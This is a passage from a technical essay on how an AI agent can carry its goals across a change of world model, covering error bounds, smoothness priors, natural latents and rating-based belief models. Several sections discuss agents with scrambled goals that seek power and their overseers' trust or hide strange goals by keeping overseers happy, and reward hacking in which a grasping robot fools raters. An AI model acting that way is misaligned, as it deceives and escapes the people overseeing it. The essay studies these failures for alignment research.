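| Action-values of merged states, within ε (Hutter) | 2ε/(1 − γ)² | Yes |
| The same, with actions merged too (Majeed and Hutter) | 4ε/(1 − γ)² | Yes |
| Averaged dynamics (Zhao and colleagues) | depends on the fit | Yes |

The bound on transitions is the exception, and an agent could compute δ as soon as it has a candidate map. But the loss in that row is measured in *translated* utility. A small δ shows that old plans still serve the translated goal, but even a δ of zero, as in the paradise example, doesn't show that the translated goal is the right one.

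### One bad state in a thousand

The guarantee about values requires a small error on *every* state. In practice, a designer would test the map on a sample of states and report the average error, but a small average error guarantees nothing once an agent optimises.

Suppose there are 1,000 states and the agent can go to any of them. The best state has a true utility of 1. The translated utility is correct on 999 states, but it assigns 10 to a state whose true utility is 0. The average error is only 10/1,000, or 0.01, but the agent goes to the bad state and loses 1, a hundred times the average error. A designer who checked 100 states at random would have missed the bad one nine times out of ten.

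An agent that moved at random would reach the overvalued state only once in a thousand tries, so the average error is a good guide to how well it would do. The average is a poor guide for an optimiser, which looks for states with high assigned utility and so tends to choose overvalued ones. Many small errors cause the same problem. If 1,000 states have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the largest overvaluation will be about 3.2σ on average.

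An average error can give a guarantee if it is taken over the right states. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states a simulation lemma that averages the error over the states and actions the plan leads to in the learned model. In the example above, the chosen plan leads to a single state with an error of 10, so this average is also 10 and correctly reflects the risk. However, the designer can't compute it before knowing the plan, and the plan depends on the errors. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes another version, which averages over the behaviour that produced the data and adds a penalty for how far the new plan departs from it. A map that people have tested in ordinary situations is therefore safer for an agent that stays in them.

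The same pattern appears when developers train AI systems on an imperfect substitute for what they want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a substitute reward misspecified if it does not preserve the true order of preference. High scores correlate with real quality early in training, but the correlation breaks down as optimisation reaches unfamiliar outputs.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare an agent that has no information about the world or what its designer wants with one that knows the world perfectly but maximises a reward function unrelated to the designer's. A robot of the first kind falls over and lies there, while a sufficiently capable robot of the second kind rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They prove that, under certain conditions, a capable agent with almost any fixed goal about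 outcomes does catastrophically worse than the first agent unless it is given an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants.

The result depends heavily on these conditions. Marklund and colleagues assume a world where almost all the outcomes a powerful agent could bring about are worth far less than the present one. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something of value. In the example with 1,000 states, a limit can help because an agent that chose at random among the 100 states it valued most would pick the bad one only 1% of the time.

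### When the translation fails badly

So far the errors have been small, at least on average. One typology sorts worse failures by what happens to the agent's utility function:

| Result of the crisis | Expected behaviour | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Utility scrambled, and the agent can't influence it | The agent probably becomes inert | Low |
| Utility scrambled, but the agent can influence it | It pursues an alien goal, perhaps strange enough for people to notice | Very high |
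| Old utility plus much noise | It pursues a wrong goal that looks familiar | Maximal |
| Old utility plus a little noise | Probably still harmful, but some built-in precautions may survive | Slightly lower |

The typology also mentions an agent that can no longer understand the world at all. That is unlikely, since the agent adopted the new model because it explained the observations better.

The agent could lose influence over its utility if the map assigned very different values to arrangements of atoms that look alike on a large scale. If nobody can control which arrangement occurs, every plan has the same expected utility. The robot on the six-square ring was in this position after averaging over all six maps. Marklund and colleagues formalise the case in the next row down, where the agent can steer towards what it values, and power and the trust of its overseers are useful for almost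 any goal.

The last two rows are harder to assess because "noise" could mean several things. The pessimism is justified if a little noise means a small average error, as the 1,000 states show, but not if it means an error of at most ε on every state, because the loss is then at most 2ε per choice. According to the typology, human values are complex, so a slightly wrong version of them may leave out something essential, which here would mean very large errors on a few states.

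Critics mostly disputed the idea that a scrambled agent would be inert. One thought an agent was extremely unlikely to become inert just because its utility was very hard to influence. The agent might gather resources to find out whether it has influence, or act on the chance that it is in an unlikely world where it has more. Another critic imagined an agent that cares only about moving a speck of dust on a distant planet, and only if the planet meets some very improbable condition. That agent would still have a reason to take over the universe, in case such a planet exists.

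The typology's author replied that the case concerned goals that are impossible to influence, not just very difficult, and that an action which helps in one unlikely world would do harm in another. That reply holds only if the gains and harms cancel exactly. Since the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, a perfect maximiser will act on an advantage of one part in a trillion just as it would on a large one. A map fitted by computer is unlikely to produce exact cancellation. In de Blanc's example, the symmetrical middle square came out as 0.503 and 0.496 rather than two equal values.

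Even with an exact tie, the agent might still act, because doing nothing would be only one of many equally good plans and the details of the program would decide between them. One critic suggested that parts of the agent, such as a routine that manages memory or improves code, might competently continue their own tasks without top-level direction. The designers would then have to build in a safe shutdown beforehand.

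People may fail to notice a scrambled goal, however strange it is, because an agent about as clever as its overseers would see the advantage of keeping them happy. A more basic objection was that an agent whose beliefs and goals are both written in one ontology can never leave it. Like the diamond-seeking agent in the first section, it would force its observations into the old terms or become more and more confused. That objection doesn't apply to de Blanc's design, in which the agent does switch ontologies.

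A designer could use the first bound in this section to make the agent cautious, by having it act only if its plan beats doing nothing by more than 2ε. This rule can fail if ε is set too low. In the example with 1,000 states, doing nothing is worth at most 1, so the bad state appears better by at least 9. An agent that set ε to the average error of 0.01 would go there, but it would stay where it was if it used the true worst-case error of 10.

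## What does the map say about things the old model had no place for?

The error bounds in the previous section compare the translated utility with the right one. For some new states, the designer never settled on a right utility because the old model could not represent them. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) illustrates two ways this can happen with a planner choosing where to build a nuclear power station on an island. The planner's model is incomplete if it contains no tsunamis, and too coarse if it treats tsunamis from every direction as the same event.

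### A line with ten times as many positions

Suppose a robot believes it stands on a line of ten positions, 0 to 9, and wants to be as far right as possible, so U(x) = x. It then learns that the line has 100 positions, ten for each old one. The obvious map is φ(y) = floor(y/10), which drops the last digit.

The translated utility is a step function. Positions 40 to 49 are all worth 4, and positions 90 to 99 are all worth 9. Moving from 89 to 90 is therefore worth as much as moving a whole old position, and the nine moves after that are worth nothing, so the robot stops at 90 instead of going on to 99. A critic gave this example in 2013, objecting that the composed utility is probably not what the robot wants, and would prefer a smooth slope such as y/10.

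De Blanc's map is stochastic, so it can smooth the steps. For example, it could divide position 45 evenly between old positions 4 and 5, which would make position 45 worth 4.5. But each new position's value is an average of old values, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which is 9. No stochastic map can therefore produce y/10, which would make position 99 worth 9.9. A slightly gentler slope, y/11, is possible.

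A more serious difficulty is that de Blanc's program chooses φ by how well the two models predict each other, regardless of how smooth the utility is. Suppose each command moves the robot ten positions in the new model, or one in the old, and leaves it in place if there is no room. The robot sees the left end from the first ten new positions and the right end from the last ten. The staircase map is then the only exact map, deterministic or stochastic.

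The staircase map also gets the best possible score under the program's objective. Each of the ten columns of the reverse map φ⁻¹ has a total probability of 1, so the 100 new positions get 0.1 each on average. Because the loss is logarithmic, dividing the probability unevenly raises the total. The lowest possible average loss is therefore ln 10 per forecast, or about 460.5 nats over all 200 forecasts (100 positions, two commands). Only the staircase map, with a φ⁻¹ that spreads each old position evenly over its ten new ones, reaches this minimum.

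With these commands the robot can't change its place within a group of ten, so the staircase map does no harm until someone gives the robot finer control. If each command moved it by one new position instead, the map would no longer be exact, and the program might blur the boundaries between groups as it blurred the middle of the corridor. Smoothing happens only when the two models fit poorly, so the map from a finer model that matches the old one perfectly isn't smoothed.

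### A prior over utility functions

The critic's remedy is to choose the new utility function, U′, directly. A designer first writes down a *prior*, which assigns each possible utility function a plausibility before anyone consults the old one. The agent then picks the most plausible U′ such that, for each old state x, U′(y) averages to U(x) over all the new states y that φ maps to x.

The slope y/10 doesn't satisfy this constraint, because its average over positions 40 to 49 is 4.45 instead of 4. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere fixes this without changing any preferences.

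The critic suggests that the prior should favour smooth functions, which give similar utilities to states the robot can quickly move between. One could measure smoothness by the sum of squared differences in utility between neighbouring positions, or by the sum of squared changes in slope, and minimise either. The table compares the results for a robot that starts near the middle of the line, can move one position at a time, and loses 0.05 utility for each step.

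| Utility function | Gain from the last step, 98 to 99 | Where the robot stops |
|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 0 | 90 |
| Smallest squared differences | 0.013 | 96 |
| Smallest squared changes in slope | 0.1 | 99 |

Minimising differences flattens the function near the ends of the line, where there are no further positions to maintain the slope. Minimising changes in slope gives a straight line. Both are reasonable meanings of "smooth", but the robot goes to a different place depending on which one is used.

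The prior could also favour symmetry by giving more weight to utility functions that stay the same when the new states are rearranged in a way compatible with the effects of the robot's actions. This works well for the hidden coin, since it makes heads and tails equally good. But the new model might split the old state "the box holds the diamond" into "the box holds the diamond" and "the box holds a perfect fake". If nothing the robot can do or see distinguishes the two, symmetry wrongly makes the fake as good as the diamond.

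As a third criterion, the prior could favour simple functions, meaning ones that a short, fast program can compute. This doesn't help on the line, because floor(y/10) is about as short as any formula for the slope.

So the designer has to supply the prior. The critic calls its contents "meta-preferences" and admits that this is only a name. For example, suppose a robot prefers a guaranteed amount of some resource to an even chance of twice as much. If it discovers a second resource, its old utility function doesn't determine whether it should be equally cautious about that one. The robot may learn that one resource can be exchanged for the other, which would help, but otherwise the designer has to supply the answer.

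### Should the parts average to the whole?

The averaging constraint is open to question. Dietrich considers an agent that thinks only in intervals, such as "from 40 up to 50". The agent could value an interval by its midpoint, its lower end or its upper end. If the designer who wrote U(4) = 4 had the lower end of the old position in mind, y/10 is right as it stands and the constraint is wrong. Dietrich's general rule is much weaker: outcomes that the new model leaves intact keep their utilities, apart from a change of scale and zero point, and the rule puts no condition on outcomes that split.

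London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, propose a condition of intermediate strength. Suppose an agent is about to divide an option A into two finer versions. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities it will give them after reflection, and q the probability it will give to the first version if it chooses A. Then

U₀(A) = E[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂],

where the expectation covers all the ways its reflection might turn out. The agent may end up valuing A more or less than before, but it can't expect a change in either direction beforehand.

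They prove that if an agent meets this condition for its best option, and thinks the two versions might differ in value, it should expect to gain by refining its values before it acts. Suppose an option worth 5 turns out to have two versions, worth 4 and 6. An agent that acts at once is equally likely to get either, so it gets 5 on average, while an agent that refines its values first can choose 6. The robot that stops at position 90 gives up this kind of gain. When reflection has a downside and each round is worth less than the one before, the agent should continue until the downside of the next round outweighs its benefit.

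The theorem gives no method for finding u₁ and u₂. It also measures the gain in refined utilities, so it assumes that reflection leads to values the agent should accept.

### States with no counterpart at all

If the old model was incomplete, it may have no state to divide. London and Mohseni suggest including a catch-all option from the start, meaning "something I haven't thought of". A newly discovered option is then a refinement of the catch-all. This restores the averaging condition, but someone has to assign the catch-all a utility without knowing what it contains.

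In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study an agent that learns from rewards and sometimes reaches a state it had never conceived of. The agent starts by giving the new state the average value of the states it already knows. They prove that this loses little reward in the long run if a "homeland condition" holds, meaning that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known one.

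The average is a deliberately optimistic guess. Rewards later correct it, but an agent in an ontological crisis receives no such rewards. The average also depends on how finely the old model divided the world. Four squares worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 average 1.5, but if the old model had listed the best square twice, once for each face of a hidden coin, the average would be 1.8.

### Carbon-14, chimpanzees and damaged brains

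Sometimes the old model has a concept that almost fits the new thing. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website that covered AI safety, discusses the carbon-14 case from the first section. Under the old chemistry, carbon-14 would more naturally count as carbon. A stochastic map could instead map it to "carbon" or "not carbon" with equal probability, which would make a carbon-14 diamond worth half an ordinary one. The agent would then prefer carbon-14 diamonds whenever they cost less than half as much, although nobody had chosen that exchange rate.

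The new physics does reveal one relevant difference, which is that carbon-14 is radioactive. Half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, so an agent that wants its diamonds to last can avoid carbon-14 without any new value judgement. But the decay rate doesn't determine whether a carbon-14 diamond counts while it exists.

Arbital compares this with the question of whether chimpanzees are persons. Someone who has only valued whole human minds learns that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have many of the same parts in a similar architecture, but with a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Knowing all this, they would still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. Redefining "person" as a certain arrangement of brain regions would settle that question, perhaps without anyone noticing.

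Brain damage causes a different problem for someone who believed in an indivisible soul. In the simplest version of that model, the soul holds a person's memories and character, and is either present or gone. A patient who is awake but no longer recognises anyone fits neither state. An ordinary map must assign the patient to one of the old states, unharmed or dead. A stochastic map represents the injury as a gamble between the two, which describes it poorly.

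The old model may also make distinctions that the new one lacks. A believer in souls may think that teleportation moves a person, but that destructively scanning someone and printing a copy kills them. If the new physics describes the same result in both cases, φ can give it only one value. One suggestion is to ask what the old concept was good for. Someone who makes lunch plans with a friend wants the friend who turns up to remember them. That concern applies to printed copies and to damaged brains, but the person has to supply it because the map doesn't contain it.

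### A judgement that structure can't make

Arbital concludes that giving an old utility function new terms decides a question of value. De Blanc's method shows why, since it computes the map φ without using U. Two designers could write the same old model and the same U, one because they care about how diamonds behave and the other because they care about a particular kind of atom. They would disagree about carbon-14, but the method would give them the same map.

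This argument applies only to differences that don't affect any of the old model's predictions. Structure can settle the others, as it did for the mirror-image dog.

Arbital therefore suggests separating the formal problem from the edge cases. The first step would be to work out how to translate "carbon" as if carbon-12 were the only kind. The agent would then identify the doubtful cases and ask its programmers about them. Arbital suggests asking the programmers rather than averaging over the possible meanings, especially if those meanings call for different plans.

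This division works well for diamond. Only about one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14, so an agent that left it alone would lose almost nothing. Carbon-13 is stable and makes up about 1% of natural carbon. Nearly every diamond the programmers could have shown the agent contains some, which is good evidence that it counts.

Chimpanzees are harder to set aside. Anyone deciding whether to clear a forest where chimpanzees live will treat them as mattering to some degree, whatever the decision. One could give doubtful states a range of utilities and act only if the plan beats doing nothing at every value in the range, but this rule favors leaving things as they are. People often avoid the question altogether. *Ontological Crisis in Humans* points out that because people have kept their everyday model, they have not had to decide which patterns of particle movements constitute pain or pleasure.

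A warm room corresponds to an enormous number of arrangements of molecules, so an agent can't ask its programmers about every old state that splits. It has to guess which differences might matter to people, which already requires some knowledge of their values. The agent may also lose track of whom to ask. If its goal system defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it has the same problem working out what "programmer" refers to in the new model.

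A commenter on Arbital doubts that this would happen in a realistic design, because whatever process taught the agent to recognise programmers from its observations could do so again under the new physics. This is a good reply for an agent that learned the concept, but not for one whose designer wrote the definition by hand.

### Different changes, different difficulties

In the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that "ontological crisis" covers several problems that need different methods. In a change of *granularity*, the model describes the same things in more or less detail. In a change of *context*, the level of detail stays the same but the surroundings or the social meaning of a concept changes. The table adds what a translation map can do in each case.

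| Kind of change | Example | What a map can do |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity: simple reduction | Heat becomes the motion of molecules | A known law linking the two theories supplies φ |
| Granularity: multiple realisability | Different brain states all amount to pain | φ can send them all to "pain", once someone has identified them |
| Granularity: incommensurability | "Mass" in Newton's and Einstein's physics | There may be no good match between concepts, even if predictions agree |
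| Environmental context | A program that reads only letters discovers punctuation | φ can drop the punctuation, but loses some of the meaning |
| Social context | People change their minds about who is a person | φ may stay the same while the right utility changes |

Pärnpuu ranks the three kinds of granularity from easiest to hardest and says that real cases often mix several of them. Multiple realisability looks easier for a translation map than the thesis suggests. A law that starts from "pain" has to list every brain state that could produce it, whereas φ starts from a brain state and has to give only one answer for it.

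One of the thesis's examples of environmental context is also less worrying than it looks. A machine that helps the local economy by driving people to work learns astronomy and finds that its contribution to the universe is close to zero. If the discovery shrinks the utility of every plan by the same factor, the ranking of plans stays the same. The machine would change its behaviour only if its new model included something bigger it could do, or if its designer had written a utility function in which small differences don't count.

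Pärnpuu classes personhood under social context, while Arbital treats it as a question about the parts of minds. Both can be involved, since brain science may change what people know about chimpanzees, but societies that denied slaves the status of persons did not need new physics to correct themselves. Pärnpuu suggests learning such concepts from how people speak and behave, and warns that an agent that does so may copy their worst practices.

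The thesis treats "warrantless" goals separately because they rest on a mistake in the original model. Its example is an agent built to end disease by getting rid of witches. If the agent's utility function counts only witches and its new model contains none, a map that sends everyone to "not a witch" gives every state the highest possible utility, so the agent has nothing left to do. An agent told to find its owner's sister, when the owner has no sister, is equally idle because every state gets the lowest utility. If the witch-hunter's utility function had counted sick people instead, the agent would still have a goal and would use its new model to target bacteria and viruses.

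## Can concepts be translated when whole states cannot?

A goal rarely depends on the whole state of the world. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent cares only about the temperature, so it would value two states equally if they differed only in where the atoms were. Suppose its utility function has the form U(x) = u(c(x)), where c(x) is the temperature in old state x and u scores temperatures. The agent then needs only a function g that gives the temperature in each new state y, instead of a map φ for whole states. The translated utility is u(g(y)).

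Two theories from 2025 cover partial translations like this. Wentworth and Lorell work out which concepts a new model is guaranteed to preserve. Lang and Forré, in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out how values attached to one set of features carry over to another.

### Two explanations of the same observations

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that agree about some observables but explain them with different latent variables. The same mathematics applies to one agent before and after an ontological crisis. For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are the readings of two thermometers at opposite ends of a room. The agent's old and new models assign the same joint probabilities to these readings, but each explains them with its own latent variables.

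- A latent variable L is a *mediator* if X₁ and X₂ are independent given L. The two readings tend to rise and fall together, but for someone who already knows the temperature of the air, one reading gives no further clue to the other.
- A latent variable C is a *redund* if either observable alone determines it, so that C = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). For example, any small patch of a picture of a bicycle may be enough to reveal the bicycle's colour.

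A *natural latent* is both a mediator and a redund. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, where the observables are the detailed states of separate chunks. Each chunk contains so many molecules that its state determines the temperature almost exactly. Given the temperature, the details of distant chunks are nearly independent, because chaotic motion destroys any other relation between them.

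### Why a mediator determines every redund

The central theorem is that if L is a mediator and C is a redund over the same observables X₁ and X₂, then L determines C. This is because anything X₁ and X₂ have in common must come through L, and C is part of what they have in common.

The exact case has a short proof. When L is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal C, so C is independent of itself. If C takes some value with probability p, then p = p × p, so p must be 0 or 1. C therefore can't vary once L is fixed.

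For the approximate case, Wentworth and Lorell measure errors by *entropy*. The entropy H(C | L) is the average uncertainty about C, in bits, for someone who knows L. It is 0 if L determines C, and 1 if L always leaves two equally likely possibilities. The bound is

H(C | L) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | L) + H(C | X₁) + H(C | X₂),

where I(X₁; X₂ | L) is the number of bits that X₁ still reveals about X₂ to someone who knows L. It is 0 for an exact mediator, and the other two terms are 0 for an exact redund. Small failures of the conditions thus cause only a small failure of the conclusion.

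Suppose the old model's concept C is a natural latent. If the two models agree about X₁ and X₂, then C is a function of any latent variable L in the new model that is a mediator. The agent doesn't need to know anything else about the new model.

Conversely, only natural latents have this guarantee. The new model might use X₁ itself as its latent variable. X₁ counts as a mediator because someone who knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it from X₂. If C is a function of every possible mediator, it must be a function of X₁, and by the same argument a function of X₂. So C is a redund. Wentworth and Lorell assume that C is also a mediator, which makes it a natural latent.

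Neither half of the argument assumes that C is a mediator, which helps an agent with a coarse goal. "Above 20 degrees" is not a mediator, because two thermometers' readings are still correlated once we know the room is above 20 degrees. But each thermometer shows whether the room is that warm, so the concept will translate. If C is also a mediator, it determines every other redund over the same observables. Two natural latents therefore determine each other, and translation works in both directions.

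### A thousand flips, twice

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is whichever side came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Before she starts, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely.

The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly a redund, since the second batch usually has the same median. By their calculation, someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first median. Most of this uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of possible coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, because the median gets harder to predict as the bias approaches one half.

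The general theorem allows 0.058 bits of error for each batch, so it guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, which removes one of these terms and lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty about the median, given the bias, is about 0.04 bits.

The quality of the bound depends on the choice of observables. A single roll of a die gives little information about its bias, and the proven error bound grows with the number of observables, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls as two observables of 500 rolls each.

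### Keeping the temperature after a change of physics

The proof also shows how to compute the translation. For each value of the new latent variable L, the agent uses its new model to predict the first thermometer's reading, then applies the old rule f₁ that turns readings into temperatures. By the theorem, all the readings possible under that value of L lead to the same temperature. This gives a function g from values of L to temperatures, which the agent can go on scoring with u.

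An agent could prepare for a crisis. It can check whether both thermometers reveal the temperature before it has a new model, because that is a fact about its old one. Wentworth and Lorell make the same suggestion to scientists who want their concepts to survive into future theories, the way Newtonian gravity survives as a limiting case of general relativity.

The latent variable can also be the whole hidden state of a model like de Blanc's. If the agent follows a fixed plan, the state at any moment mediates between earlier and later observations. Any feature that the agent's past observations reveal and its future observations would reveal again is therefore a function of the new state. This gives a partial translation map even when no exact map exists for whole states.

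### What the theorem needs

The theorem requires the two models to agree only about the chosen observables, X₁ and X₂. If an agent changed models because the old one predicted badly, the models can't agree about everything, which is also why there is usually no exact map between their states. But a classical and a quantum model may assign nearly the same probabilities to thermometer readings in a warm room. A lemma in the paper implies that if the new model's probabilities for the readings differ from the old model's by a KL divergence of ε bits, the error bound grows by at most ε, averaged over cases weighted by the old model's probabilities.

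The observables must also exist in both models. The textbook version of the gas example uses the positions and speeds of molecules in each chunk. De Blanc's agent can't use those, because its new model may not contain them. It would have to use something that both models describe, such as the thermometers.

A natural latent may not exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ always satisfy some equation f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) and are independent given its value. Suppose two coins match 90% of the time. Every combination of heads and tails is possible, so f₁ and f₂ can always agree only if both are constant. But the coins are still correlated given a constant, so they have no exact natural latent. Using the first coin as an approximate natural latent leaves an error of 0.47 bits, because the first coin can't be reliably determined from the second.

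Even Carol's coin is not a perfectly clean case, because an exact bias has infinitely many digits and no batch of flips can reveal them all, so we have to round it. Suppose we sort biases into ten equal bands. One batch of 1,000 flips leaves about 0.3 bits of doubt about which band is right. Two batches share about 3.9 bits of information in total, and about 1 bit of that remains once the band is known, because coins in the same band can have different biases. Narrower bands would reduce this remainder but make the right band harder to identify. The band still translates well, because translation depends only on how reliably each batch reveals it.

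For an agent with a goal, a more serious problem is that entropy is an average. A situation with a probability of one in a thousand adds at most 0.001 bits, even if it leaves a yes-or-no concept completely undecided, which is far less than the error in Carol's example. But an optimiser may seek out that situation, as with the one overvalued state in a thousand described earlier.

Redundancy may also pick out the wrong concept. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are videos from two cameras in the diamond vault, and the old model doesn't include tampering. Both videos seem to reveal whether the diamond is there. In the new model, a thief might have produced some of the same videos by putting a picture of the diamond in front of both cameras. The theorem still holds, but the concept it carries over is "the cameras show a diamond". The theorem doesn't apply to the sealed box, because no observation depends on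 the box's contents, so "the box holds the diamond" isn't a redund over anything the robot can see.

These cases arise because an exact redund is a function of X₁. A goal about it therefore looks much like a goal about an observation, which de Blanc wanted to avoid. The translated goal differs in that it applies to L. If L describes only the air in the room, an agent that held a match under a thermometer would change the reading without changing L, and would gain nothing. If L also describes the match, then under the recipe for g the false reading would count as a warm room.

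### Values as weighted sums of features

Lang and Forré start from a different problem. People train AI systems by rating their behaviour, and a rater who misunderstands what happened will give a misleading rating. If a robot hand only appears to grasp a ball, a rater may give it a good rating because they believe it succeeded. A trainer who knew what the rater believed could apply that rating to grasping rather than to what the hand actually did.

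Their model describes each possible course of events ξ by the strengths f₁(ξ), f₂(ξ), … of a list of features. A person gives each feature a weight, and the value of ξ is the weighted sum

G(ξ) = r₁f₁(ξ) + r₂f₂(ξ) + …

The person receives an observation o, not ξ itself, and uses it to form a belief about the strength of each feature. They rate o by applying the same weights to the believed strengths. In matrix form, G = Fr and the ratings are Br, where each row of F lists actual strengths and each row of B lists believed ones. Lang and Forré call the list of features, F, B and the set V of weights considered possible a *belief model*. V must be a linear space, such as all weights or all weights that satisfy some linear equations.

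In one of their examples, a child rates four stories, whose features are known:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The ratings of stories 2 and 4 give weights of 2 for non-linear telling and −1 for moral lessons. The ratings of the other two stories then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. These four ratings are enough to value every other story with these features.

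In general, two sets of weights fit the same ratings if their difference r′ satisfies Br′ = 0. The *ambiguity* that remains in the value of events is therefore

{Fr′ : r′ is in V and Br′ = 0}.

The ratings leave no ambiguity about values if every r′ in V that has no effect on ratings also has no effect on values. Lang and Forré call a belief model with this property *complete*. A belief model is complete if the actual features of every course of events are a weighted sum of the features people believed they saw in some observations. If V allows all weights, this condition is also necessary.

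Ambiguity can be dangerous, as in a second example where a person rates pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. If they never believe they see a hole, the column of B for security holes is all zeros, so any weight for that feature fits the ratings, and a trainer could infer that holes are good. Adding one piece of code in which the person notices a hole removes the ambiguity, even if they still miss the other hole, because the trainer's model of their beliefs accounts for the oversight.

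### Translating features, and covering

A *linear ontology translation* is a matrix Ψ that turns the feature strengths of one model into those of another, so that f(ξ) = Ψf̂(ξ) for every course of events ξ. For example, the old model of the household robot that collects spare change has one feature, the amount of money in cents. Its new model counts pennies, nickels and dimes, so Ψ is the row (1, 5, 10).

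Ψ runs from new features to old ones, the same direction as φ. Values go the other way, since

r · f(ξ) = r · Ψf̂(ξ) = (Ψᵀr) · f̂(ξ).

If the robot gave each cent a weight of 1, its new weights are Ψᵀr = (1, 5, 10). These weights define the translated utility U∘φ in the special case where utility is a weighted sum and the map is linear. An agent that already knows its old weights needs only Ψ to calculate the new ones.

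This form also makes errors easier to control. If every translated feature is within η of its correct value, the translated utility is off by at most η times the sum of the absolute weights. In the story example, that sum is 6, so errors of up to 0.1 in each feature change a story's value by at most 0.6. The earlier bounds on lost utility then apply with ε = 0.6.

Lang and Forré need more than Ψ because their trainer doesn't know the weights. In their terms, one belief model *covers* another if, for any weights the other allows, it allows weights that give the same values to all events and the same ratings to all observations. Their theorem is that a model covers another if some Ψ translates both the actual and the believed features. The covering model must also allow the translated weights Ψᵀr, a condition the printed theorem omits. Without it, a model that allowed only weights of zero could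 count as covering. If the covered model allows all weights, the converse also holds.

A covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. But if it is complete, any weights that fit the ratings give the right value to every course of events, so the trainer doesn't need to find out which features the person uses. Lang and Forré tentatively propose using the internal features of a large AI model, in the hope that people's concepts are weighted sums of them.

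An agent in an ontological crisis could use this to recover a goal that it can't translate directly. It could collect ratings from its designer, fit weights to its own new features, and check whether any ambiguity remains. It would need to know how the designer's beliefs depend on what the designer sees, and its new features would have to be rich enough to express the designer's features.

Assuming that value is a weighted sum of features is also restrictive. A left glove and a right glove are worth something only as a pair, so "a matching pair" would have to be a separate feature. A model with the single feature "goodness" fits any values perfectly, as Lang and Forré point out, but one would already need to know the values to know its feature strengths.

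### The hand and the button

Lang and Forré's most detailed example uses a 2×2 grid containing a hand and a button. The hand acts three times, and each time it can press or move left, right, up or down. A press is worth 1 if the hand is on the button's square, and everything else is worth 0.

The rater watches from below. They see which column the hand and the button are in but not which row, and they see presses but not attempted moves. When several sequences of events fit what they saw, the rater considers them equally likely. The trainer knows all this, and also knows that only presses can have value, but doesn't know which ones.

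Without a further assumption, the ratings do not determine the value. Suppose the true values were changed by adding 1 for pressing directly above the button and subtracting 1 for pressing directly below it. The two cases look the same from below, and the rater always considers them equally likely, so the changes cancel in every rating and no number of ratings could reveal them.

Now suppose the trainer knows that the rater doesn't care about the orientation of the grid. The value of a press must then stay the same under the square's rotations and reflections, which are automorphisms of the grid. This leaves only three unknowns: the value s of pressing on the button's square, the value a of pressing on a square next to it, and the value d of pressing diagonally opposite. If the hand starts diagonally opposite the button, three recordings are enough to find them:

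| What the rater sees | What the rater believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Three presses in different columns | The hand stayed diagonally opposite | 3d |
| An action with no visible effect, then two presses in different columns | The hand moved next to the button (probability 1/3) or hit a wall | 2a/3 + 4d/3 |
| The hand enters the button's column, then an action with no visible effect, then a press | The hand reached the button (probability 1/3) or is still next to it | s/3 + 2a/3 |

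The probabilities are 1/3 because three moves leave the hand in its column, and two of them run into a wall. The ratings are 0, 0 and 1/3, which give d = 0, a = 0 and s = 1. The trainer has recovered the right values even though the rater was never certain that the hand was on the button.

The rater's features might be "on the button", "next to it" and "diagonally opposite". The trainer can instead use a feature for every combination of positions and action, and allow only symmetric weights. That model covers the rater's and has no ambiguity. Without the symmetry restriction, it would still cover the rater's model, but it would bring back the ambiguity between pressing from above and from below.

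The symmetry is an assumption about what the rater values, and the ratings don't test it. If the rater preferred presses from above, the trainer's model would exclude the right answer and still fit every rating. The symmetric prior in the previous section had the same weakness, since it made a perfect fake as valuable as a diamond.

### Several concepts at once

Many goals depend on several concepts, some about the whole world and others about only one part of it. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, first set out in 2025, is about when two models must divide information into the same concepts.

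*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with an information desk. Visitors ask questions from a known list, and clerks keep the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the goal is to keep the total amount of text fetched small. Good notebooks keep shared information in one place, so that nobody fetches it twice. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary compression, which mixes all the information together, so that even a simple question may require unpacking everything.

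Kirchner (2026) gives a small numerical example in *Elementary condensation*. A coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools, and then each of three words is chosen from two words on that topic. The table shows how many bits a clerk must read under three ways of filing this information.

| Questions about | Least possible | Each word filed separately | Topic tagged with all three words | Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 only |
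|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
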